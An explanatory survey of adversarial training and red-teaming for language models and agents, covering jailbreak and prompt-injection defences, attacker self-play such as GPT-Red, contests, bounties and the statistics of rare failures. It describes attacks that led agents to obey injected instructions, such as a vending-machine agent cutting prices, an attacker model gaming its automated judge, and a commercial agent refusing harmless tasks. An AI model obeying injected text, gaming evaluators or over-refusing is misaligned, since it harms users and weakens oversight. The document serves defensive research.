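Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate, and how that amount grows as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship is close to a straight line, so that roughly

$$\text{attack computing} \propto (\text{defence computing})^{s}$$

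where $s$ is the slope of the line. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. At every model size tested, $s$ was below 1, so when both sides double their computing, the attacker gains. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack was new to the model.

Increasing model size did help the defender, since attacks on larger models needed more compute for the same amount of defence compute. If this continues, attacking a very large adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the projection goes far beyond the sizes tested, and it assumes attackers keep using roughly the same methods. Howe and colleagues also point out that their defender used a compute-intensive search to find its training attacks. Continuous or latent training would find them with less compute,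 and might make the compute needed for attacks rise faster as defence compute grows.

### Who tested what

The three studies with the most detailed comparisons measured transfer in quite different ways.

| Study and model | Attacks in the test, by degree | Test and judge | Tries allowed | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dékány and colleagues, MixAT on Llama 3 | Fourth: suffixes, rewriting, human-written jailbreaks | 40 HarmBench requests | One success among seven approaches; 500 steps for suffixes | Refused 60% of XSTest, up from 2% |
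| Hu and colleagues, distributional training on Llama 3 | First: generated prompts. Fourth: suffixes, rewriting, random changes | 100 JailbreakBench requests; StrongREJECT score above 0.5 | One success in 20 rewrites, 1,000 random changes or 1,024 generated prompts | Refused 54% of XSTest, up from 34% |
| Howe and colleagues, classifiers of many sizes | Second: longer search. Third: another suffix program. Fourth: moved text | 500 texts with known labels | Up to 128 search steps | Accuracy steady or better |

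Testing only one answer per prompt can understate the risk from users who can regenerate answers. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from their hardened Llama model. As they raised the randomness of its answers, the average share of harmful ones barely changed, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten increased.

The headline figures for MixAT, distributional training, skill combinations and target-free training all come from each method's inventors. Other teams have retested some of them. Dékány and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama 3 model trained with latent adversarial training. When they trained their own version with the public code, the attacks succeeded on 67.5%, and they could not reproduce the released model's lower rate. Hu and colleagues, using more tries and the generated prompts, succeeded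 on 94% of requests to the released model.

MixAT held up better in its retest. Hu and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 version that had also been trained on suffixes. Suffixes succeeded on only 4% of requests and rewriting on 3%, close to the 2.5% and 7.5% that MixAT's developers had reported. But the generated prompts, which the developers had not tested, succeeded on 77%.

Two of the developers of continuous adversarial training also worked on the distributional study, so its figures for that method are not independent. The retests of MixAT and latent training are independent, but the teams that ran them were proposing rival defences and had a reason to look for attacks that would defeat the older methods.

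## Current AI agents trained against prompt injection: developers' reports and outside tests

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read a user's email, search the web or run code. It therefore constantly reads text written by strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Teaching the model to refuse, as in jailbreak training, does not help because the user's request is legitimate. The agent should complete the request and ignore any instructions it finds while doing so.

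Training for this has to reward two things at once. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, write the reward for one run of an agent as

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{injected}}$$

The first term measures how much of the user's task the agent completed, and the second how much of the injected task. An agent that does only what the user asked scores 1. An agent that does both tasks or neither scores 0, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything.

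Mou and colleagues used six fixed templates for their training injections, while OpenAI trained a second model to write injections.

### Self-play between attacker and defender

OpenAI calls this attacker GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop in which attacker and defender learn at the same time. A program picks a task, such as a web search, and one of several defending models to carry it out. It also picks where GPT-Red may write, such as in a single search result, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address.

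GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original search result. It drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it based on what the defender did, as a human attacker would. Automatic checks then reject any injection that breaks the rules, for example by editing something a real attacker could not reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for it. The program inserts valid injections and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red gets a reward if the injection achieves its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and for completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models.

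In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, much as Redwood's contractors kept reusing tactics that worked. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each defender separately.

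They also ran a controlled comparison with a smaller defender, training some copies against a fixed attacker and others against one that learned alongside them. The second group became robust faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests. This supports dmz's wish for constant retraining, though all the tests in this comparison used "direct" injections, in which a user's own message tries to override the instructions of the product's developer.

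GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against OpenAI's models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already contributed to earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

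### How well GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 differ greatly in difficulty.

| Test | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red in held-out environments | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red's injections in scenarios from a 2025 contest | Over 96% |
| Injections that people wrote for the same contest | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" injections, which imitate a model's own written reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
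| GPT-Red's strongest stored injections, unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks | From just over 50% to 89% |

The last row is the best evidence on transfer. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's injections by how often they worked on a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, which is the second degree of "unseen". It also excluded one dataset for each kind of task from training, along with all coding agents. Wallace and colleagues add that scoring mistakes sometimes made a perfect result impossible. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of the strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% against GPT-5.6.

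Robustness therefore transferred to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both training and testing, except the contest injections in the third row. People wrote those in 2025, so nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6.

The contest results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also use different measures. Against GPT-5.1, an older model, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. The figure for GPT-5.6 is the share of attempts that succeeded, which was less than 4%. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the easier scenarios, but the success rate per attempt is not enough to calculate how many scenarios GPT-Red could eventually break.

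GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the contest test and revise its injections, so the attack was adaptive. But it had been trained against GPT-5.5 and earlier models, and Wallace and colleagues report no test in which they trained it further against the finished GPT-5.6. The Go program KataGo repeatedly failed tests in which attackers were trained against the finished program.

#### What the attacker misses

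After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red's training included fewer images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and MIT Technology Review reports that it is still weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try. A defender trained on GPT-Red's output would get no practice against those.

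### Separating the effect of the attacks from the effect of the training

Comparing a model before and after adversarial training can exaggerate what it learned from the attacks. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, to use tools in simulated settings such as a hotel booking system. They trained one version on three of their six attack templates and tested it on the other three. For comparison, they trained another version on tasks without attacks.

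| Training | Attack success rate on the three test templates | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 37.19% | 65.57% |
| Tasks without attacks | 28.75% | 71.98% |
| Three other templates | 26.92% | 73.31% |
| All six templates | 25.45% | 74.59% |

Training without any attacks cut the success rate of the test templates by 8.4 percentage points. Training on three other templates cut it by only 1.8 points more, and training on the test templates themselves cut it by just another 1.5. The small gap between the last two rows is therefore weak evidence of transfer, because the model learned little from the attacks even when it trained on the test templates.

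Including attacks in training made more difference on AgentDojo, a separately built set of agent tasks. Training without attacks lowered the success rate from 29.16% to 27.08%, while training with all six templates lowered it to 18.34%. Mou and colleagues say that AgentDojo uses one of those templates, so this result is mainly about transfer to new tasks.

Training a smaller Qwen3 model without attacks raised the attack success rate on the paper's own benchmark from 25.05% to 32.41%. A more capable agent may also be better at carrying out an attacker's orders. Adding attacks to the training lowered the rate to 22.76%.

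The same six templates serve as an outside test of commercial models. Against GPT-5, which OpenAI released before it began using these learned attackers, a template already common in earlier benchmarks succeeded 1.18% of the time, while the other five succeeded between 33% and 59% of the time. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the familiar template succeeded 3.53% of the time and the others between 23% and 63%. Testing only the familiar template would have made both models seem nearly immune.

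### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence

All of those templates were fixed in advance. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how much a defence's apparent strength can change when the attacker adapts to it. They compare their method with Meta-SecAlign, which they consider the best earlier openly available defence. Meta-SecAlign uses simple, fixed injections to train the model to prefer answering the user over answering the attacker.

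Chen and colleagues changed both the training attacks and the objective. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections and another scored how far each had diverted the model being trained. They repeated this 30 times, making 240 attempts against the current version of the model, and then trained it on the best injection found.

The objective concerns how strongly the model prefers the good answer to the bad one. In simplified notation, both methods minimise

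$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_0)\big), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{good}} \mid x_{\text{injected}})}{p_\theta(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x_{\text{injected}})}$$

where $m$ is the trained model's preference, $m_0$ is the original model's preference, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.1. Comparing with the original model stops training from changing the model so much that it loses its usefulness. Meta-SecAlign measures $m_0$ on the text with the injection. SecPO measures it on the same text with the injection removed.

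Suppose an injection completely fools the original model, so that $m_0$ is $-50$ with the injection and $+50$ without it. After some training, $m$ reaches 0, where the model finds both answers equally likely. Under Meta-SecAlign's objective, this is already a large improvement, so the loss is below 0.01 and training nearly stops. Under SecPO's objective, the loss is about 5, and the push towards the good answer is roughly 150 times as strong.

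The table shows attack success rates for Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. SEP is a set of ordinary text tasks. In tests that allow many tries, an attack counts as successful if at least one try works.

| Test | Tries | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 6 | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, genetic search | 800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, tree search | 800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
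| SEP, newly trained attacker | 10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

SecPO and Meta-SecAlign look almost equally good against fixed attacks. Under adaptive attack, Meta-SecAlign is hardly better than no defence, while SecPO still stops most attempts. Other teams had already reported adaptive attacks that succeeded against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, so the evidence for this weakness does not come only from a rival's tests. Two of SecPO's developers had also worked on its predecessor, SecAlign.

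Outsiders have not scrutinised SecPO's own figures as closely. The last row covers only 80 cases, of which seven failed, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 17%. To create the newly trained attacker, Chen and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model against each defence, using 100 examples. This was a tiny effort compared with GPT-Red, and a larger attacker might succeed more than 1.8% of the time.

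#### Where the improvement came from

Part of the gain came from the new training objective. When Chen and colleagues changed only the training attacks and kept Meta-SecAlign's objective, genetic search on SEP still succeeded against Qwen in 60.9% of cases. When they also changed the objective, the rate fell to 13.3%.

To save computing, they had reused injections found while training Llama 3.1, a smaller model, rather than search for new ones against Qwen. With the old objective, the same attack succeeded against Llama 29.2% of the time, less than half its rate against Qwen. This fits the finding from jailbreak training that training works best when the developer generates attacks against the model being trained. With the new objective, the rates were nearly equal, at 12.3% for Llama and 13.3% for Qwen.

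Robustness also transferred far beyond the training data, which contained only single questions with accompanying text. The model had not been trained to resist injections as an agent, yet fixed injections succeeded in only 7.6% of 1,838 complex agent tasks, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. Injections inside images, a different kind of attack from any in training, never succeeded in up to 1,600 tries per case. They succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign. Few results for image classifiers or chat models show such strong transfer in the fourth degree, so an independent replication would be valuable.

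In 75 of the 140 agent tasks where an injection succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the work was done would not have noticed anything wrong.

### Training a model's activations to ignore the injection

Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, the long working-out that many current models write before they answer. Methods that train on a model's output become more expensive when each example includes thousands of words of reasoning. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid this by training on activations just before the model starts to write:

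$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{injected}})[\ell,t] - h_{0}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\theta}$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the trained and original models at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The sum covers roughly the last six tokens of the prompt. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, and they are the same with or without an injection. If the activations match there, the model should begin its answer as if there were no injection. As in SecPO, the target is the original model's response to clean text.

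Shah and colleagues compared this with output consistency training, which teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it would have given to the clean text. Both methods used 500 simple injections from fixed templates for training, so neither is adversarial training in the strict sense. For a harder test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time against undefended models.

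On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, output training worked better than activation training against one set of fixed attacks but worse against the newly trained attackers. The fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The newly trained attackers succeeded 57.4% and 37.0% of the time, respectively. A developer who chose between the methods using those fixed attacks would have picked the one that is weaker against an adaptive attacker.

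Activation training also did better against the new attackers on three of the other four models, though neither method worked well on one of these three, Gemma 4. Output training did better on Phi-4 but left it with much lower accuracy on ordinary tasks. On most models, both methods kept accuracy close to the original, though activation training reduced it slightly more. These tests used single prompts, so they don't show how well activation training protects an agent over many steps.

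### The cost on ordinary tasks

An agent could resist injections by ignoring everything it reads, but it would then be useless for many tasks. AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks, tests for this failure. In one, the user asks the agent to look up the rating of some shoes bought that day and to order a different pair if the rating is below 4.0. The agent has to act on the rating without following instructions on the page that displays it.

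SecPO's version of Qwen completed 71.7% of these tasks, the same as the undefended model, and its average score on six other benchmarks barely changed, from 88.9% to 89.1%. Chen and colleagues also tested commercial models. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a much larger model than Qwen, completed only 70.0%. They found that many of its failures were refusals of harmless tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether training against injections caused those refusals, but it does show that a well-defended commercial agent can still refuse too much.

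OpenAI states that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested specifically for over-refusal, but neither the announcement nor the paper gives the scores. GPT-5.5's good result on AgentDyn is mildly reassuring, since OpenAI had trained that model on injections from earlier versions of GPT-Red. However, the result came before the strongest attacks.

### What a developer's report can establish

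OpenAI could attack its models before release, using details that outsiders rarely get, such as the probability a model assigns to each word. It could also run a much larger search. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that a separate automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests used over 700,000 hours of computing on standard graphics processors, which would take one processor about 80 years. No university group could match that, and failures that such a search misses should be harder to find.

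But OpenAI also chose the scenarios, the attacker and the scoring. It keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. MIT Technology Review reports that a separate team, entering a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025, found an attack very similar to the fake chain-of-thought injections at around the same time. This was an unplanned, partial check on OpenAI's results, showing that human attackers also find at least some of the weaknesses that GPT-Red finds.

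GPT-5.6's improvement over earlier models may not all come from its training on injections. The models differ in many other ways, including their general training, and a more capable model may be better at telling a user's request from a stranger's. Wallace and colleagues do not report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. In ToolHazard, a comparable control accounted for most of the apparent gain on unseen templates. The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% on fake chain-of-thought injections is probably too large for general progress to explain, but GPT-Red's contribution to the smaller improvements is unknown.

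Outsiders can attack OpenAI's released models but cannot see how the company trained them. Chen and colleagues found that fixed injections succeeded in 20.8% of complex agent tasks with GPT-5.5 and 7.6% with their own model. The models ran inside different agent software, which can affect how an agent handles outside text, so the gap may not come from the models alone. Chen and colleagues describe the two models as about equally secure against attacks on AgentDojo that allowed up to 800 adaptive attempts per task.

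## What human attackers can and cannot measure

An agent that resists 800 injections in a row may still fail often enough to matter. An attacker chooses each injection to do damage, so the results don't support any particular failure rate. Even if the 800 were random samples of the text the agent will read in use, they would only support a rate below about 1 in 270, which is far from high-stakes reliability. Testers can estimate a rate by labelling ordinary outputs, but this becomes very expensive when failures are rare. Paying people to attack the system finds failures cheaply but doesn't measure their rate.

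### Counting failures in ordinary outputs

If a system fails on a share $p$ of its outputs, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who labels $n$ random outputs and finds no failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

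Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 labelled outputs with no failures. One failure among them would loosen the bound to about 1 in 63,000. To expect less than one failure in 100 million outputs, a company would need 300 million labels, three times as many as it would need to check every one of those outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues tested Redwood's injury classifiers on about 100,000 labelled snippets and estimated 3.0 failures per 100,000 filtered outputs for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier. In use, the system keeps drawing completions for a prompt until one passes, so even a prompt whose completions the filter mostly blocks usually ends up with an output. Such prompts rarely have an accepted completion in the test data, so dividing missed injuries by accepted completions would not have given the finished system's failure rate.

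Suppose half of the prompts are quiet scenes, where the filter accepts 90% of completions, and half are battles, where it accepts 10%. Out of 100 completions of each kind, the filter accepts 90 quiet ones and 10 battle ones. If 1% of the accepted battle completions contain an injury and none of the quiet ones do, the failure rate among accepted completions is 0.1%. But in use, half of all outputs continue a battle, so the failure rate in use is 0.5%.

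Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted completion a weight of $w(x) = 1/a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the share of completions for prompt $x$ that the filter accepts. They estimated that share from 100 extra completions per prompt. The failure rate is then

$$\hat F = \frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)}$$

where the sums cover the accepted completions, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if completion $y$ contains an injury and 0 otherwise. In the example, each battle completion counts nine times as much as a quiet one, which gives the correct 0.5%.

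The 95% intervals run from 0 to 7.0 failures per 100,000 for the baseline and from 0 to 5.6 for the final classifier. Ziegler and colleagues warn that these intervals are probably too narrow. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, and with about 100,000 prompts, one missed injury with a weight of 100 would have added roughly 100 failures per 100,000 to the estimate, more than 30 times the published figure. A sample with only two or three misses could easily contain none with such a high weight.

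If the true rates were exactly 3.0 and 2.2 per 100,000, a tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would have to label this many outputs from each classifier:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.000052}{0.000008^2} \approx 6.4 \text{ million}$$

The two samples would contain about 190 and 140 failures. The calculation also assumes perfect labels, but Redwood's contractors disagreed with each other on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets, about 130 times the baseline's estimated failure rate. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using statistical methods for rare events, some of which estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, which take fewer samples to estimate.

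#### The price of one failure

Redwood's team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline by random sampling would take 30,000 labels at 33 cents each, or about $10,000. At that price per label, comparing the two classifiers would cost about $2.1 million per classifier. A contractor using the rewriting tool found a failure of the baseline in 13 minutes on average, for about $8.

Most of this saving comes from looking for failures on purpose, and little from the tool. At the same rate of pay, the 20 minutes contractors needed without the tool would cost about $12. Random sampling finds failures that the system would really produce and shows roughly how often they would occur, whereas an attacker may find a sentence that the generator would never write.

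### Time to break as a measure

Redwood's team calculated the time to break by dividing the total time contractors spent on a classifier by the number of failures they found. The clock stopped after five minutes of inactivity. This gives the average gap between failures, which can be much shorter than the time to the first one. A contractor who spends three hours discovering a trick and then uses it 20 times in the next two hours averages 15 minutes per failure. A criminal with the same skills who needs only one failure would have worked for three hours.

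The result also depends on the attackers' skill, their tools and how well they know the system. Larger prizes attract better attackers and keep them trying for longer. So the time attackers take to break a system is only an upper limit on how hard it is to attack, and a developer who wants assurance needs a lower limit. If contractors need 26 minutes, someone more skilled may need two.

The average also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose attackers spend 100 hours on each of two versions of the forum filter and find 200 failures in each, so the time to break is 30 minutes for both. All of filter A's failures are veiled remarks that only some readers would take as threats. Of filter B's failures, 190 are like that and ten are plain death threats, which are much more serious. If only plain threats count, the time to break filter B is ten hours. Attackers find none in 100 hours on filter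 A, so the $3/n$ rule supports an average of more than about 33 hours.

How often users will receive a threat depends on how many people send threats and how they word them. Neither average of the attackers' working time measures these things.

### Experienced attackers and automated attacks

Redwood's contractors were mostly new to this work, whereas *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used experienced attackers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. Through an ordinary chat window, they attacked four defences, including circuit breakers and the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues, each applied to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and a reviewer and a language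 model checked their successes.

Against the three openly available defences, human attackers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, a closed model called Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried, though with a somewhat different set-up. Because Cygnet was more robust than circuit breakers against automated attacks, a developer who relied on automated tests would have chosen it, even though it was less robust against people.

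The human attackers had the advantage of being able to hold a conversation, and 92% of their successes took more than one message. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, so some of the gap may come from the number of messages allowed rather than from who carried out the attack. The human attackers were also at a disadvantage because they could not see the model's internals, while some of the programs could.

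The results also show a problem with measuring how long attacks take. Li and colleagues report that successful attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and that these times did not follow the success rates. One reason is that the average leaves out failed attempts. If an attacker tries 100 requests, succeeds on 20 after 13 minutes each, and gives up on the other 80 after 30 minutes each, the average successful attack takes 13 minutes, but the attacker works for 133 minutes per success. Redwood avoids this error by dividing the total working time by the number of successes.

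Experience with jailbreaks does not replace knowledge of the subject. In a separate test, the same attackers tried to recover biology knowledge from a model trained to forget it. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, and 30 minutes per question was too short, so Li and colleagues gave them 240 hours in total for 43 questions. They still did better than the automated attacks, but they succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences. A biologist might have done better, so the test is weak evidence of what a biologist could extract.

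### What contests add

Contests bring in many more attackers than a company could hire. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) combined a contest with automated attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Three of the defences used training to resist attacks. Attack success rates reached 100% against circuit breakers and 96% against Meta-SecAlign, and StruQ failed in every case tested.

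More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. At least one contestant succeeded in each challenge, including the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues also attacked with an automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each.

The contest does not show that a typical person is better than the automated search. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest's advantage came from pooling many people with different ideas, while the search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved its results. Automated attackers have also improved since then. OpenAI's GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than the human contestants had in another 2025 contest.

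#### Three success rates from one contest

The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The contest had 44 scenarios, such as getting an agent to reveal another patient's medical records, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Government institutes in Britain and the United States helped judge disputed cases.

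By these counts, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published success rate is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session could include several attempts. The rate by target was 100%, since contestants got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. A developer could honestly quote any of these three figures for the same contest.

The session rate was 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks in the chat. More capable models were not consistently harder to break. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

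Success rates per attempt are also a poor way to compare defences. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and 23.8% succeeded when a filter called PromptGuard protected it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful injection, so people who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that worked counted as another success. Nasr and colleagues also say that beginners, or people submitting the same text repeatedly, may account for most attempts and lower the rate.

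### Thousands of hours against Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented long test of this kind concerns filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. The system is therefore more like Redwood's filter than like a chat model trained to refuse.

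The training data is almost entirely synthetic. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in plain language. The permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medicines, so that the classifiers also learn what to let through. A language model then wrote requests and answers on both lists, and programs translated and paraphrased them or put them into known jailbreaks. A language model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, some spread over several messages. Redwood had needed contractors for this work. The labels came from the list of topics. To reduce wrong refusals, the team added a large pool of harmless text.

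#### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on nearly all questions in a field. The attackers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They worked for about 4,700 hours, as estimated from usage logs (90% interval 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, the best attacker got answers to six.

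One report at first looked like a complete success, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier blocked an answer. Adversarial training could not have fixed that error, and testing the classifier alone would not have found it.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours supports, by the rule of $3/n$, an average of more than 1,000 hours per jailbreak. But the rule counts all hours equally, and an hour of a beginner's attempts is much weaker evidence than an hour of an expert's. The prototype tested in those hours also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks left out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.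 The 3,000-hour result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems.

#### The next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a later system of the same design and two replacements against attackers, who now had eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk break if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

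| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

Four of the 13 breaks in the first row got answers to all eight questions. The people who found those four reported spending 27 hours on average, far less than the 1,000 hours that the earlier bounty seemed to support. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27-hour average excludes everyone who failed, and the thresholds and questions had changed. Even so, the earlier result was a poor guide to how long a successful attacker would need against a system practical enough to use.

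The second system appears to be about twice as robust as the first, but this estimate is based on only two breaks of the second system, out of 15 across both. If the two systems were equally hard to break, two or fewer of the 15 breaks would still be in the second about a quarter of the time. Rare failures therefore make it difficult to compare systems, even when people search for them deliberately.

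The second and third systems had almost the same number of breaks per query, but attackers found those in the third faster, after 33 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues had changed the questions and the bounty payments in between, which may explain the difference. No attack in the bounty got the third system to answer all eight questions as fully as an unguarded model would. But expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

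The final system first uses a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activations that Claude already produces as it writes. This takes so little computation that the probe can check every exchange and pass the suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. The whole system uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the second system does. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out fully detailed answers. The system also had the fewest breaks per query of the four.

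Here the same system did well on both robustness and over-refusal. But most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so chemists and biologists will probably be wrongly refused more often than one time in 2,000. Anthropic also designed the system, the questions and the scoring. Nobody reports a version of these classifiers trained without synthetic attacks, so we cannot tell how much of the robustness came from training on those attacks.

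A break does not always give the attacker the full abilities of an unguarded model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Counting breaks overstates the danger when the attack makes the model less competent. But the loss varied so much between these two attacks that someone may find another that barely lowers accuracy.

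### Using people and programs together

Contractors remain useful for controlled comparisons, because a developer can decide who attacks which system and for how long. Contest entrants choose their own targets, so differences between models' results may partly reflect which models attracted the best attackers. But a contest is much more likely to include someone with an idea the developers never had. Experts who know a defence's design can attack its particular weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers details of the design.

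All of these attackers miss failures they cannot set off, such as those tied to a secret trigger. They also have limits that a real attacker may not. Li and colleagues point out that a criminal usually wants answers to a few questions, not 240, and can spend far more than 30 minutes on each. Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. Automated judges are models too, and attackers can fool them. In one of the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand, and human judges decided appeals in their contest.

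By 2026, developers were combining people and programs at several stages. People discover a new kind of attack, and a program produces variations for training, as in Anthropic's synthetic data. Programs also replay attacks that people have found. Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks from its 2025 contest and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. One attempt caused violations on 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, and ten attempts caused them on nearly all of the behaviours for most models. Replaying attacks is an easy way to check whether a new model has old weaknesses, but as models improve, a fixed collection becomes a test of attacks that developers already know.

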